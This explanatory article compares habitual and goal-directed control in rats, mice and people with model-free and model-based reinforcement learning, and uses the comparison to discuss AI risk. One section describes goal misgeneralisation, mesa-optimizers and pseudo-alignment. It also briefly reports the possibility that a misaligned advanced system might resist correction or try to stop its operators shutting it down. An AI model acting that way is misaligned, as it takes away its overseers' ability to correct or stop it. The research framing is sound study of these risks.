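# Habitual and goal-directed control in animals as an analogy for AI risk

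## What are habitual and goal-directed control, and why compare them with AI systems?

Habitual control and goal-directed control are two ways an animal can select an action. To tell them apart, psychologists usually start by teaching a hungry rat in a small chamber that pressing a lever brings food. They then let the rat eat that food until it wants no more, a step called outcome devaluation. Finally, they return the rat to the lever to see whether it still presses. In this last step, called an extinction test, pressing brings no food. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes this as the typical procedure in rodents. Withholding the food matters because a rat that received unwanted food after each press could learn during the test that pressing no longer brings anything it wants.

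Whether the rat presses depends on how much training it has had. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats with 16 training sessions pressed less once the outcome had lost its value, but rats with two, eight or 31 sessions kept pressing. The results after two and eight sessions do not fit the simple account in which animals begin by acting for a goal and form habits with practice.

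The rats that cut back were under goal-directed control. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) sets two criteria for it: the action has to reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal has to want that outcome when it chooses. Under habitual control, past reinforcement or repetition has tied the response to a situation, which then triggers it even if the outcome is now worth nothing to the animal. In practice, researchers label an action a habit because the animal fails to adjust it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green et al., 2026) counts lever pressing as habitual when it persists despite a change in the value of the reward or in what the lever does.

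Both modes are useful. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a street. This works best as a habit that persists however often the road turns out to be empty. Travelling to a new address, however, requires some thought about where each turn leads. Dolan and Dayan think both modes probably operate at once in a healthy animal and compete for control, so watching a rat press a lever does not reveal why it presses.

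### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The comparison with artificial agents runs through reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its basic terms carry over to the rat without much strain. The state is the situation the agent is in: the chamber, the lever, perhaps a light that signals food. The reward is a number for how good the immediate result is. A policy is a mapping from states to actions, so "when the light comes on, press" is a fragment of one. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead from a given state or after a given action. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, write the value of a state under a policy as the expected sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step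 of delay:

v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps later adds 0.81 to the value of the present state.

Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides learning algorithms into model-based ones, which use a world model, and model-free ones, which look for a good policy by trial and error without learning a world model.

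Suppose that pressing the lever was worth 0.8 to the hungry rat and grooming was worth 0.1. A model-based agent works through a tree of possible futures. It predicts that pressing brings food, finds that food is now worth 0, and grooms. A model-free agent relies on a cached value, a stored estimate that changes only with further experience of the action. Its cached value for pressing is still 0.8, so it presses. Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, whereas a tree with four actions at each of ten steps has more than a million branches. But the agent needs a lot of experience to get its cached values right. Dolan and Dayan see this trade-off as a reason for a brain to have both kinds of control.

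Neuroscientists therefore tend to model goal-directed control as model-based and habits as model-free. Alignment researchers have drawn the same parallel while debating whether a useful AI system has to be goal-directed. Equating habits with model-free learning is somewhat disputed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that recent accounts instead tie habits to the strength that comes from repetition.

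### How a system learned, and how it acts

The word "model-free" can describe a training method or the behaviour of the resulting agent, and much confusion about AI systems comes from conflating the two. An agent trained with a model-free method can still learn to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no explicit world model, but the researchers could use simple classifiers on its internal activity to decode where it would move and which way it would push each box later in the game. In some levels, the decoded plan changed from an appealing but blocked route to a longer one. The researchers could also steer the network's behaviour by altering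 these internal plans.

The opposite combination also exists in a technique called Dyna, which uses a world model to help train cached values. The agent can then act from the cache without planning when it makes a choice. Dolan and Dayan discuss Dyna as a possible parallel to what the brain does at rest.

Developers have used model-free reinforcement learning to train language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Hanna and Corrado treat a thought as an action that earns no reward and changes nothing outside the agent, and they prove that the best possible policy never takes one. Training can still select thoughts if the agent's starting policy already contains better behaviour that a thought can trigger. In their toy example, a corridor with a reward at the far end, the agent first learned to think and then walk to the reward. After more rounds of improvement, it walked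 there without thinking first. This roughly resembles practice turning deliberation into habit, within a single learning process.

We therefore can't determine an agent's control mode (how it selects an action when it acts) from the name of its training algorithm alone. We have to test the trained agent or examine its internals.

### Learning the wrong goal

AI safety researchers worry about capable agents that have learned to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward there, apparently because it pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Suppose a household robot is rewarded for putting toys in a toy box, which always stands under the window during training. The owners later move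 the box next to the door, and the robot steers around the furniture, picks up every toy and piles them under the window. Its designers intended it to put toys in the box (the intended goal), but it learned to put them under the window (a proxy goal), and both goals earned the same reward throughout training. If the robot had driven into the sofa instead, that would have been a failure of capability, which is usually easier to notice and less able to do damage.

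The toy robot misgeneralises whether it predicts where each toy will end up or has a stored response to the feel of a toy in its gripper. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure without requiring an internal representation of a goal. The system's behaviour only has to amount to performing some task well, and the system must have been capable of performing the intended task in the same setting. Langosco and colleagues do require the agent to act "in a goal-directed manner", but they judge this from the path the agent takes. A psychologist would not accept that as evidence of goal-directed control without a devaluation test, because a well-drilled habit can look just as purposeful.

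The concept of a mesa-optimizer, by contrast, concerns a system's internal workings. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish the purpose for which someone shaped a system from any goal the system itself pursues. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. In machine learning, the training algorithm is an optimizer, which they call the base optimizer. If the network it produces also searches in this way, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective.

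Imagine a network that plans routes for delivery vans and is rewarded in training for punctual arrival. It trains in a quiet town, where short routes are fast, and learns to compare candidate routes internally and pick the shortest. In a congested city it will be just as good at finding short routes, but the vans will be late. A different network could have done equally well in the town by storing one good route for each address. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs, so this second network would not be one, although its training record would not show the difference.

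Training finds a mesa-objective that performs well on the training cases, without any programmer writing it down. If the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on those cases but not elsewhere, Hubinger and colleagues call the system pseudo-aligned. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and later heads for red objects when the doors are blue. They distinguish inner alignment, the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective, from outer alignment, the task of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want. They expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar conditions because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective. They acknowledge that this assumes internal search gives a system coherent objectives, and they consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient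 for that.

### Where the terms line up, and where they do not

The proposed correspondence looks roughly like this:

| Animal term | Reinforcement-learning term | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Situation or cue (the lever, a light) | State | Input, such as a camera image or a user's request |
| Knowledge of what an action brings | World model | A built-in simulator, or predictions that the network has learned to make |
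| Goal-directed control | Model-based action selection | An agent that plans as it acts; a mesa-optimizer, if the planning arose in training |
| Habitual control | Action from cached values or a stored policy | An agent that runs a learned policy without predicting consequences |
| Outcome devaluation | Change of reward with no new experience of the action | Change of what the agent is to aim for, with no retraining |
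| No true equivalent; nearest are bodily needs and a changed contingency | Reward function | The designers' intended goal |

The last row is the weakest because a rat has no designer, and so no intended goal to miss. Natural selection does not supply one, since it intends nothing. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration, in which natural selection is the base optimizer, genetic fitness is its objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers that may decide against having children. They do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. Langosco and colleagues similarly mention food and love as proxies for fitness. Lever-press experiments also do not measure fitness.

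Such experiments do offer two closer stand-ins. Bodily needs set what an outcome is worth (water is worth more to a thirsty animal), so a sated rat that keeps working for food is working for something its body no longer needs. The experimenter can also change the contingency, the rule that links action to outcome. Manusky and colleagues reversed it, so that a drink came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. Mice trained for longer pressed more than mice trained briefly, and so got fewer drinks.

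In both cases, behavior is judged by what the animal itself wants, whereas an AI system is judged by what its designers want. This limits what a devaluation test can establish. If a rat stops pressing, the test shows that its action depends on what it now wants. An agent with a proxy goal could pass the same test. For example, if someone made the spot under the window worthless to the toy robot, a planning version would stop piling toys there, even though its goal had been wrong from the start.

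The animal work can give AI researchers a way to test whether an agent's control is habitual or goal-directed, separately from whether its goal is right. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose, but have not run, a machine version of the experiment. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, make the outcome worthless, and test both without feedback. They warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little, and they put more weight on interventions inside the network.

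### The question for AI risk

Suppose two agents have the same proxy goal and are equally skilled in training, but only one predicts the consequences of its actions. Does that agent do more harm, and which of the two is easier to correct?

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the basic reason to fear an agent that plans. If the part of the agent that scores outcomes is biased, a better model of the world could make matters worse by helping the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. If a chair blocks the usual path to the window, a planning robot finds another way round, while a robot with stored responses may get stuck.

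A planner may be easier to correct than a habit when what it values is easy to change. The goal-directed rat changed its behaviour without further experience of pressing, which a habit would have needed, but the experimenter could easily change what the food was worth by feeding the rat. Anyone who wants to correct a planner with a proxy goal must find out what it values and be able to change that, possibly against resistance. Langosco and colleagues raise the possibility that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal would try to stop its operators from shutting it down.

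## How do experimenters tell a habit from a goal-directed action?

Experimenters tell a habit from a goal-directed action by changing something that should matter to a goal-directed animal and seeing whether its behavior changes. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, trace this method to an old dispute about what animals learn. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response but isn't part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that the animal learns which outcome its action brings. On Thorndike's view, a rat trained to press a lever for food should keep pressing even when it no longer wants the food or when the lever no longer produces it, whereas on Tolman's view it should press less in both cases.

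Experimenters can test for a habit by lowering the value of the food (outcome devaluation) or by changing what pressing the lever does (contingency degradation and omission). Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that most habit research relies on devaluation in practice.

### The devaluation test, step by step

Researchers first restrict the rats' food so that they will work for more, then train them to earn it by pressing a lever, over perhaps four daily sessions in a short course or 15 in a long one. Usually only some presses earn food, because rats that have been rewarded every time soon give up in the extinction test. This happened in *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, where rats had to make five nose pokes in a row and every complete sequence earned a reward. Once the rewards stopped, the rats completed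 so few sequences that the researchers had to count individual pokes instead.

After training, researchers make the food unattractive. They can do this by injecting a rat with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill, so that it comes to dislike whatever it has just eaten. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), every rat received the same injections and spent the same time with its training food. Some rats ate just before an injection and the others ate the following day, without one, so only the first group could connect the food with the illness. Any difference between the groups' later pressing therefore comes from that connection rather than from the general effects of being ill.

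Experimenters can instead feed the rat until it wants no more. In the same experiments, a rat had an hour of free access to the food it had earned in training and then went straight to the lever. On another day, it filled up on a different food before the same test. Because the rat was full on both days, fullness alone would not explain a difference in how much it pressed. If it presses less only after eating the food that the lever used to deliver, the likely cause is that this food has lost its appeal.

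Both treatments take place away from the lever. Drummond and Niv explain that the rat neither sees nor presses the lever during the treatment, so any link between seeing it and pressing it should survive. Researchers also need to check that the treatment worked. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, offered their rats two types of pellet after each test. The rats showed a preference of at least 80% for the type they had not just filled up on.

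Finally, the rat returns to the lever for the extinction test. Withholding the food prevents new learning, but rats notice that the lever no longer delivers food, and they press less and less whether they want it or not. Watson and colleagues point out that the gap between the valued and devalued conditions is often widest early in the test and shrinks as pressing declines. A researcher who counts presses over a longer period is therefore more likely to find no difference and to report a habit.

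Suppose a rat presses a lever 5 times a minute after filling up on the food it earned in training, but 12 times a minute after filling up on another food. It must have known which food the lever brings and combined this with the food's current value. If it had pressed 12 times a minute after both foods, most researchers would call the pressing a habit. But equal rates are weaker evidence than different rates, because a rat that never learned what the lever does, or that still likes the food, would also press equally often.

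### How training changes the result

Adams and Dickinson (1981) developed the devaluation test, in which food is made aversive by pairing it with illness. Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food became aversive. Rats that had made 500 kept pressing much as if the food were still good. This became the classic evidence that practice turns an action into a habit.

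The rule for when a press produces food also affects whether pressing becomes a habit. A ratio schedule rewards a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. An interval schedule rewards the first press after a certain time has passed. If that time is 30 seconds, a rat that already presses every few seconds gains almost nothing by speeding up. Dickinson and colleagues reported in 1983 that rats on interval schedules became insensitive to devaluation sooner than rats on ratio schedules. They suggested that a rat on an interval schedule experiences little connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, which would weaken its knowledge that pressing brings food. A later proposal relies more on the uncertain delay between a press and its reward.

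The reward schedule can determine whether the same animal acts out of habit or toward a goal. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Gremel and Costa (2013) in which mice pressed the same lever for the same pellets, on a ratio schedule in one context and an interval schedule in another. The mice were goal-directed in one context and habitual in the other.

Interval schedules don't always produce habits. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats trained on two levers stayed sensitive to devaluation when rewards became available every 90 seconds on average, but lost that sensitivity when the average was 15 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule also received more rewards in total, so the rate alone may not explain the difference.

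### Tests that change what the action does

In a contingency degradation test, the food keeps its worth but the rat no longer needs to press for it, or needs to less than before. Researchers often measure the contingency as the difference that a response makes to the chance of an outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome | response) − P(outcome | no response)

Suppose that in a given stretch of time, pressing brings a pellet with probability 0.6 and waiting brings nothing. ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is then 0.6. If the experimenter adds free pellets so that waiting also brings one with probability 0.6, ΔP drops to zero and pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. A goal-directed rat should then press less, even though it is just as hungry. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus* tested this by giving each rat a free reward in every pause between trials for three days and comparing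 its pressing in extinction tests before and after.

*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* points out a flaw in experiments that weaken the contingency without eliminating it, for example by lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3. Pressing still raises the chance of a reward, so if it has no downside, a person who wants as many rewards as possible should keep pressing at full speed. Someone who does so might therefore be acting out of habit or with a perfect understanding of the task.

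An omission test removes that ambiguity by making the response counterproductive, as Manusky and colleagues did when they reversed the rule for their mice. A mouse that keeps pressing under the reversed rule loses something it wants. But unlike in a devaluation test, the new rule is in force while the researchers measure the pressing, so a mouse that persists may have a strong habit or may be slow to learn the new rule.

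If these tests all measured the same thing, they should give the same result for the same animal. They roughly did in the experiment by Manusky and colleagues, where the briefly trained mice, which had coped better with the omission rule, also pressed less after 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food they had earned. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus*, the tests gave conflicting results. Rats trained with grain pellets pressed less after filling up on pellets, which suggests goal-directed action, but neither giving them free pellets nor pairing the pellets with illness reduced their pressing, which suggests a habit. The researchers could not explain the inconsistency. It means that "goal-directed" and "habitual" partly describe how an animal did on a particular test.

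### What brain lesions separate

The best evidence for two control modes comes from experiments that damage particular parts of the rat brain. These experiments compare the damaged rats with rats given a sham lesion, which is surgery without the damage. Much of the work concerns the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, and two neighbouring areas of the prefrontal cortex.

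Yin and colleagues (2004) gave rats enough training to make the sham group insensitive to devaluation. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral (outer) striatum had the same training but still pressed less once the food had lost its value. Drummond and Niv add that blocking dopamine there during training has a similar effect. Yin and colleagues (2005) found the opposite effect after damage to the dorsomedial striatum, which is nearer the middle of the brain. Rats that would otherwise have adjusted to the change in value kept pressing.

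Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, found a similar split in the cortex. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area were insensitive to the food's value after both limited and extended training. Rats with damage to the infralimbic area remained sensitive to it even after extended training.

| Damaged area | Training | Less pressing after devaluation? |
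|---|---|---|
| None (sham surgery) | Moderate | Yes |
| None (sham surgery) | Extended | No |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Extended | Yes |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Enough for intact rats to adjust | No |
| Prelimbic cortex | Limited or extended | No |
| Infralimbic cortex | Limited or extended | Yes |

The dorsomedial and prelimbic results are weak evidence by themselves, because brain damage could make a rat insensitive to devaluation just by confusing it or impairing its memory of what the lever does. The dorsolateral and infralimbic results are harder to explain this way, because the damaged rats adjusted to the food's new value and the intact rats did not. The damage seems to have removed something that normally keeps a well-trained rat pressing the lever.

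*Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* reports recordings from both parts of the striatum, in some rats during early training and in others after more than eight weeks. The difference in how the two areas became active shrank with extended training, so it is too simple to say that practice transfers control of an action from one area to the other. Lesions show that an area is necessary for some behaviour, but both areas may still be active while a well-trained rat performs it.

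### Rats that stay goal-directed

Practice alone does not always produce a habit, even when it makes an action more automatic. Garr and Delamater trained rats to press a left lever and then a right one, for either 20 or 60 daily sessions. By the end, the rats with 60 sessions were more accurate and less variable than the others, and they varied less in how long they took to start. An observer would probably have said they were acting out of habit. But after filling up on the pellets they had been earning, rats in both groups performed fewer left-right sequences, so their behavior was still sensitive to the value of the food.

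After devaluation, rats trained for 20 sessions took longer to start the sequence, while rats trained for 60 sessions started about as fast as usual but hesitated before the second press. Garr and Delamater take this to mean that goal-directed control had moved from the start of the sequence to its end. Drummond and Niv describe a related experiment by Balleine and colleagues (2005), in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the rats were full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

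The same animal can appear both habitual and goal-directed within a few seconds, depending on which movement the researcher counts. The result can also depend on whether the researcher counts single movements or whole sequences. *Hierarchical Action Control* cites rats trained on two action sequences. Their individual responses were insensitive to both devaluation and contingency degradation, which would suggest a habit. But the rats performed the sequence that led to the devalued food less often, which would suggest goal-directed control.

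The rats with 60 sessions may have stayed goal-directed partly because of the schedule, which rewarded every correct sequence with a pellet. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports that goal-directed control of lever pressing appeared to grow with training on ratio schedules, the reverse of what the classic account predicts. However, the schedule can't be the whole explanation, because Adams also rewarded every press and did get habits.

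A choice between foods may also keep behavior goal-directed. According to Watson and colleagues, habits do not emerge when animals learn more than one action, each with its own outcome. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* similarly notes that many studies found no habits even after extensive training. But Bar Or and Klavir (2021) found an exception in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*. They trained mice on two levers that delivered different rewards, and after extensive practice the mice no longer adjusted their behavior when one reward lost its value.

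Whether a habit forms also depends on whether something signals that the lever is available. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus*, rats working for sugar solution became insensitive to devaluation when the lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial. Rats that also pressed five times for each reward, but always had the lever in front of them, remained goal-directed. This fits the idea that a habit is a response to a stimulus, since a clear stimulus should make such a response easier to form. It also suggests that the number of training sessions is an unreliable measure of how habitual an animal has become.

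### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported producing habits in a laboratory experiment with 31 volunteers, who pressed buttons for snacks. After three days of training, people adjusted less to devaluation than after one day. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) wrote that this was still the only published experiment to show such an effect in humans. They reported that their own five attempts had all failed.

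Two of these experiments used avoidance instead of reward. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a white square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from its stimulator and told the students that wrist would get no more shocks. A student acting from habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. The second avoidance experiment used loud noise and replaced one threat with another. De Wit and colleagues also tried a slips-of-action task, in which participants learn that some outcomes have lost their value and must stop responding for them. The remaining two were attempts to replicate the snack study. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments.

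The failures have some weight, because each experiment had at least 24 people per group, compared with 15 or 16 in the original. But 99 trials in a single sitting is much less practice than a rat gets in weeks of daily sessions, or a person gets in years of tying their shoes. The shock experiment also tested each person on only nine trials.

Four laboratories then ran the snack task on five samples totalling 306 people, having preregistered their main analysis (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022, *Determining the effects of training duration*). Participants pressed one button for sweet snacks and another for salty ones, with a reward becoming available every ten seconds on average. They trained for one day or three, ate one of the snacks until they were full of it, then continued the task in extinction. In all five samples, people cut back more on the button for the snack they had just eaten,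 and the length of training had no significant effect. When Pool and colleagues combined their data with those of the earlier snack experiments, the effect of devaluation was slightly larger after short training (0.54 against 0.41, in standardised units), but chance could easily explain the difference.

The averages hid two rather different groups, which made it look as if people stayed goal-directed throughout. Pool and colleagues found that the data were best described by a group of 94 people who clearly adjusted and a group of 212 who adjusted little or not at all, in similar proportions after one day of training and after three. They suggest that the task may have created habits in most people within a day, which would explain why the experiment showed no effect of extra training.

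Stress might help explain who adjusted. Among the 199 people who completed all the questionnaires, those with little worry and discontent did become less sensitive to devaluation with longer training, while those with more seemed insensitive from the start. Pool and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and it shows only a correlation.

More recent experiments have tried to make laboratory practice resemble ordinary life. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* attributes earlier failures to induce habits through overtraining to unfamiliar surroundings and short training crammed into a few sessions, whereas everyday habits take weeks or months to form. It reports that longer training did produce habits in its task. The earlier failures therefore don't show that people are immune to overtraining, but the effect is surprisingly hard to reproduce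 with the methods researchers have used most.

### Inferring a habit from what is missing

The human results are hard to interpret partly because the standard test directly measures only goal-directed control and infers habit from its absence. Watson and colleagues object that goal-directed control can be absent for other reasons. An animal may be confused, may not have learned what the lever does, or may be trying out responses after noticing that the rewards have stopped. The outcome may also not have lost enough value. For example, a person may keep pressing for crisps because they would still enjoy another one. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

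Animal experiments are also often too small to detect a modest effect of devaluation, so a nonsignificant result does not show that there is none. In the first experiment of *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus*, devaluation no longer had a significant effect on 13 rats after six sessions of the main task, which by the usual standard means that they had formed a habit. In a second experiment, rats working for sugar were also insensitive to devaluation, but rats working for pellets adjusted to it after five, 17 and 43 sessions. The first experiment had therefore probably grouped together rats that differed in their sensitivity to devaluation.

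A drop in pressing is better evidence, but it can also mislead about how the animal behaved before the test. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward restored goal-directed control of a habit. Watson and colleagues warn that filling a rat with food before the test may itself be such a change. The rat might have pressed out of habit every day of training and then, feeling unusually full, started to take the outcome into account. Bouton's findings also suggest that a habitual animal may still know what its action brings, even though that knowledge isn't controlling what it does.

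One remedy is to measure how sensitive each animal is to devaluation instead of classifying it as habitual or goal-directed. Watson and colleagues suggest wider use of a sensitivity index, which subtracts responses for the devalued outcome from responses for the valued one. The rat that pressed 12 times a minute for the valued outcome and five for the devalued one would score seven. A faster rat that pressed 24 and ten times would score 14 despite cutting back by the same proportion, so the index has to correct for overall rates of pressing. A low score still doesn't show what is driving the behaviour.

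To identify a habit, researchers need evidence that distinguishes it from other failures. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* uses timing to do this. Participants learned two sets of responses, practised one of them more, and then had to switch between them. When they answered within about half a second to a second, people with extensive training favoured the practised responses more than people with moderate training. When they took between two and a half and three seconds, the difference largely disappeared. If extra practice had merely tired people or weakened their grasp of the task, extra time should not have helped so much. The result is consistent with a practised response that comes to mind quickly but can be overridden by slower, deliberate control.

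## How does reinforcement-learning theory explain the two control modes?

Reinforcement-learning theory usually models habits as choices based on cached values and goal-directed actions as choices based on a world model. The equations for each show how quickly that kind of choice responds when an outcome's value changes.

For example, a hungry rat can press a lever or pull a chain. Pressing the lever yields a food pellet and pulling the chain yields a sip of sugar water, each with probability 0.9. The rat values a pellet at 10 and a sip at 6, in arbitrary units.

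### How a cached value changes

A cached learner keeps one number for each action and corrects it after every try. The standard way to do this is temporal-difference learning:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Q(s, a) is the cached value of taking action a in situation s. After the action, the animal receives a reward r and enters a new situation s′, where max Q(s′, a′) is the cached value of the best available action. The discount factor γ reduces that later value. The prediction error δ is the reward plus the discounted later value, minus Q(s, a). The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error is added to Q(s, a).

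In the example, a trial ends with the pellet or the sip, so no further action follows and the middle term is zero. The update then reduces to Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr, the form that *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) uses for the last step of a task. The lever's value climbs from zero and settles around 9, where the errors cancel out because nine presses in ten bring a pellet and an error of +1, and the tenth brings nothing and an error of −9. The chain's value settles around 5.4 in the same way.

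### How a planner reaches the same number

A planner calculates the value of an action from its world model, using the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and R(s′) is what arriving there is worth to the animal now. The planner multiplies the two for every situation the action could lead to, and the Σ means that it adds up the results. With only one step to look ahead, the lever comes to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and the chain to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. The cached learner arrived at the same values, so both rats prefer the lever and an observer can't tell them apart.

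Now the experimenter makes the pellet worthless. The planner changes the pellet's value from 10 to 0, calculates 0 for the lever and 5.4 for the chain, and switches to the chain at once. The cached learner still has 9 stored for the lever. If its learning rate is 0.1, each press that earns nothing of value lowers the stored value by a tenth, to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90 and then 5.31. The lever's value drops below the chain's only after the fifth press.

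In an extinction test, a cached learner that still likes pellets would go through the same five steps. Only a difference in pressing between the valued and devalued conditions is evidence of a planner, and a planner shows that difference from the first press.

A higher learning rate would make the cached learner adapt faster, but also make it more sensitive to chance. At a rate of 0.5, one worthless press would lower the lever's value from 9 to 4.5, and the rat would switch to the chain. A single miss while the pellets were still good would have the same effect, and one press in ten is a miss. At 0.1, a rat starting from 9 would need five misses in a row to switch, which has a probability of one in 100,000.

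Most tasks take more than one step. A rat usually has to press the lever and then put its nose into the food magazine, the tray where the pellet lands. To learn the value of pressing, the cached learner has to bootstrap, which means using its estimated value for the next action in place of the reward that follows. Suppose both values start at zero, the food is worth 1, α is 0.1 and there is no discounting. After the first pellet, entering the magazine is worth 0.1, but pressing is still worth 0, because entering was worth nothing when the rat pressed. Pressing is worth 0.01 after the second pellet and 0.028 after the third. A planner can link the press to the food after seeing the sequence once.

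### Trusting the more certain controller

An animal with both controllers would need some way to choose between a cached value of 9 and a calculated value of 0, a process called arbitration. The most influential account of arbitration comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. In their model, each controller keeps a range of possible values for every action, and the spread of that range measures its uncertainty. The controller with the smaller spread supplies the value for that action. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds, so a rat that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time is not uncertain about the lever's value, even though each press is a gamble.

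The animal then chooses by a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher values without always picking the best one:

P(a) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

The larger β is, the more consistently the animal chooses the action with the highest value. With β at 0.5, a rat using the cached values of 9 and 5.4 would choose the lever about 86% of the time. A rat using the planner's values of 0 and 5.4 would still choose it about 6% of the time, so occasional presses for a worthless pellet don't rule out goal-directed control.

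The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. The planner's model of the task may be wrong, and its calculations are error-prone because a real brain would have to skip some branches of a large search tree. Daw and colleagues represent these calculation errors as noise that builds up with every step of the search. The cache has almost no such noise because it only looks up stored values, but those values take a lot of experience to become accurate. Daw and colleagues also assume that the task might change at any time, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant and neither controller's estimates ever become fully certain.

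In the simulations, both controllers began equally uncertain, but the planner's uncertainty always fell sooner because it made better use of each trial. More training reduced the uncertainty that came from inexperience, but not the noise in the planner's search. For the lever press, which was two steps from the food, this noise eventually made the planner less certain than the cache, so the cache took control and the simulated animal kept pressing after the food had lost its value. Entering the magazine required one less step of search, so the planner kept control of that action however long the training lasted.

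A version of the task with two actions and two different foods also stayed under the planner's control, because each action got a smaller share of the animal's experience, which hurt the cache more than the planner. The model therefore accounts for the classic finding that extended training produces habits, and for the exceptions seen in complicated tasks and in actions close to the reward. It also fits Balleine's rats, which cut back mainly on the last step before the food. The evidence on magazine entry itself is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues relied on, the effect was significant only in the combined data from the intact rats and two groups with lesions.

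The model also suggests a different explanation of incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. A rat trained while hungry performs some actions less when full only if it has previously eaten the food when full. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system has to learn the food's new worth. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that eating the food makes the planner's estimates more certain, which lets the planner take control from the cache. If so, a rat with a lesion that disables the cache should not need this experience, whereas on the usual explanation it still would.

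In this account, acting from habit can be rational, because both controllers serve to maximize the animal's reward and the cache takes over when its estimate is likely to be better. The two can also be combined. An animal could search a few steps ahead and then use a cached value for everything further on, a common technique in artificial reinforcement learning.

However, the planner's early advantage can't explain the rats that seemed habitual after very little training and goal-directed after more. The model also reduces each trial to a single press and a single entry, so it can't represent the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

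### Weighing speed against accuracy

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray object that the earlier model uses noise in the planner's search as an ad hoc stand-in for every limit on thinking, such as time, memory and energy. They also point out that the model's planner keeps running even when the cache is in control, so a well-practised animal should take as long to decide as a novice.

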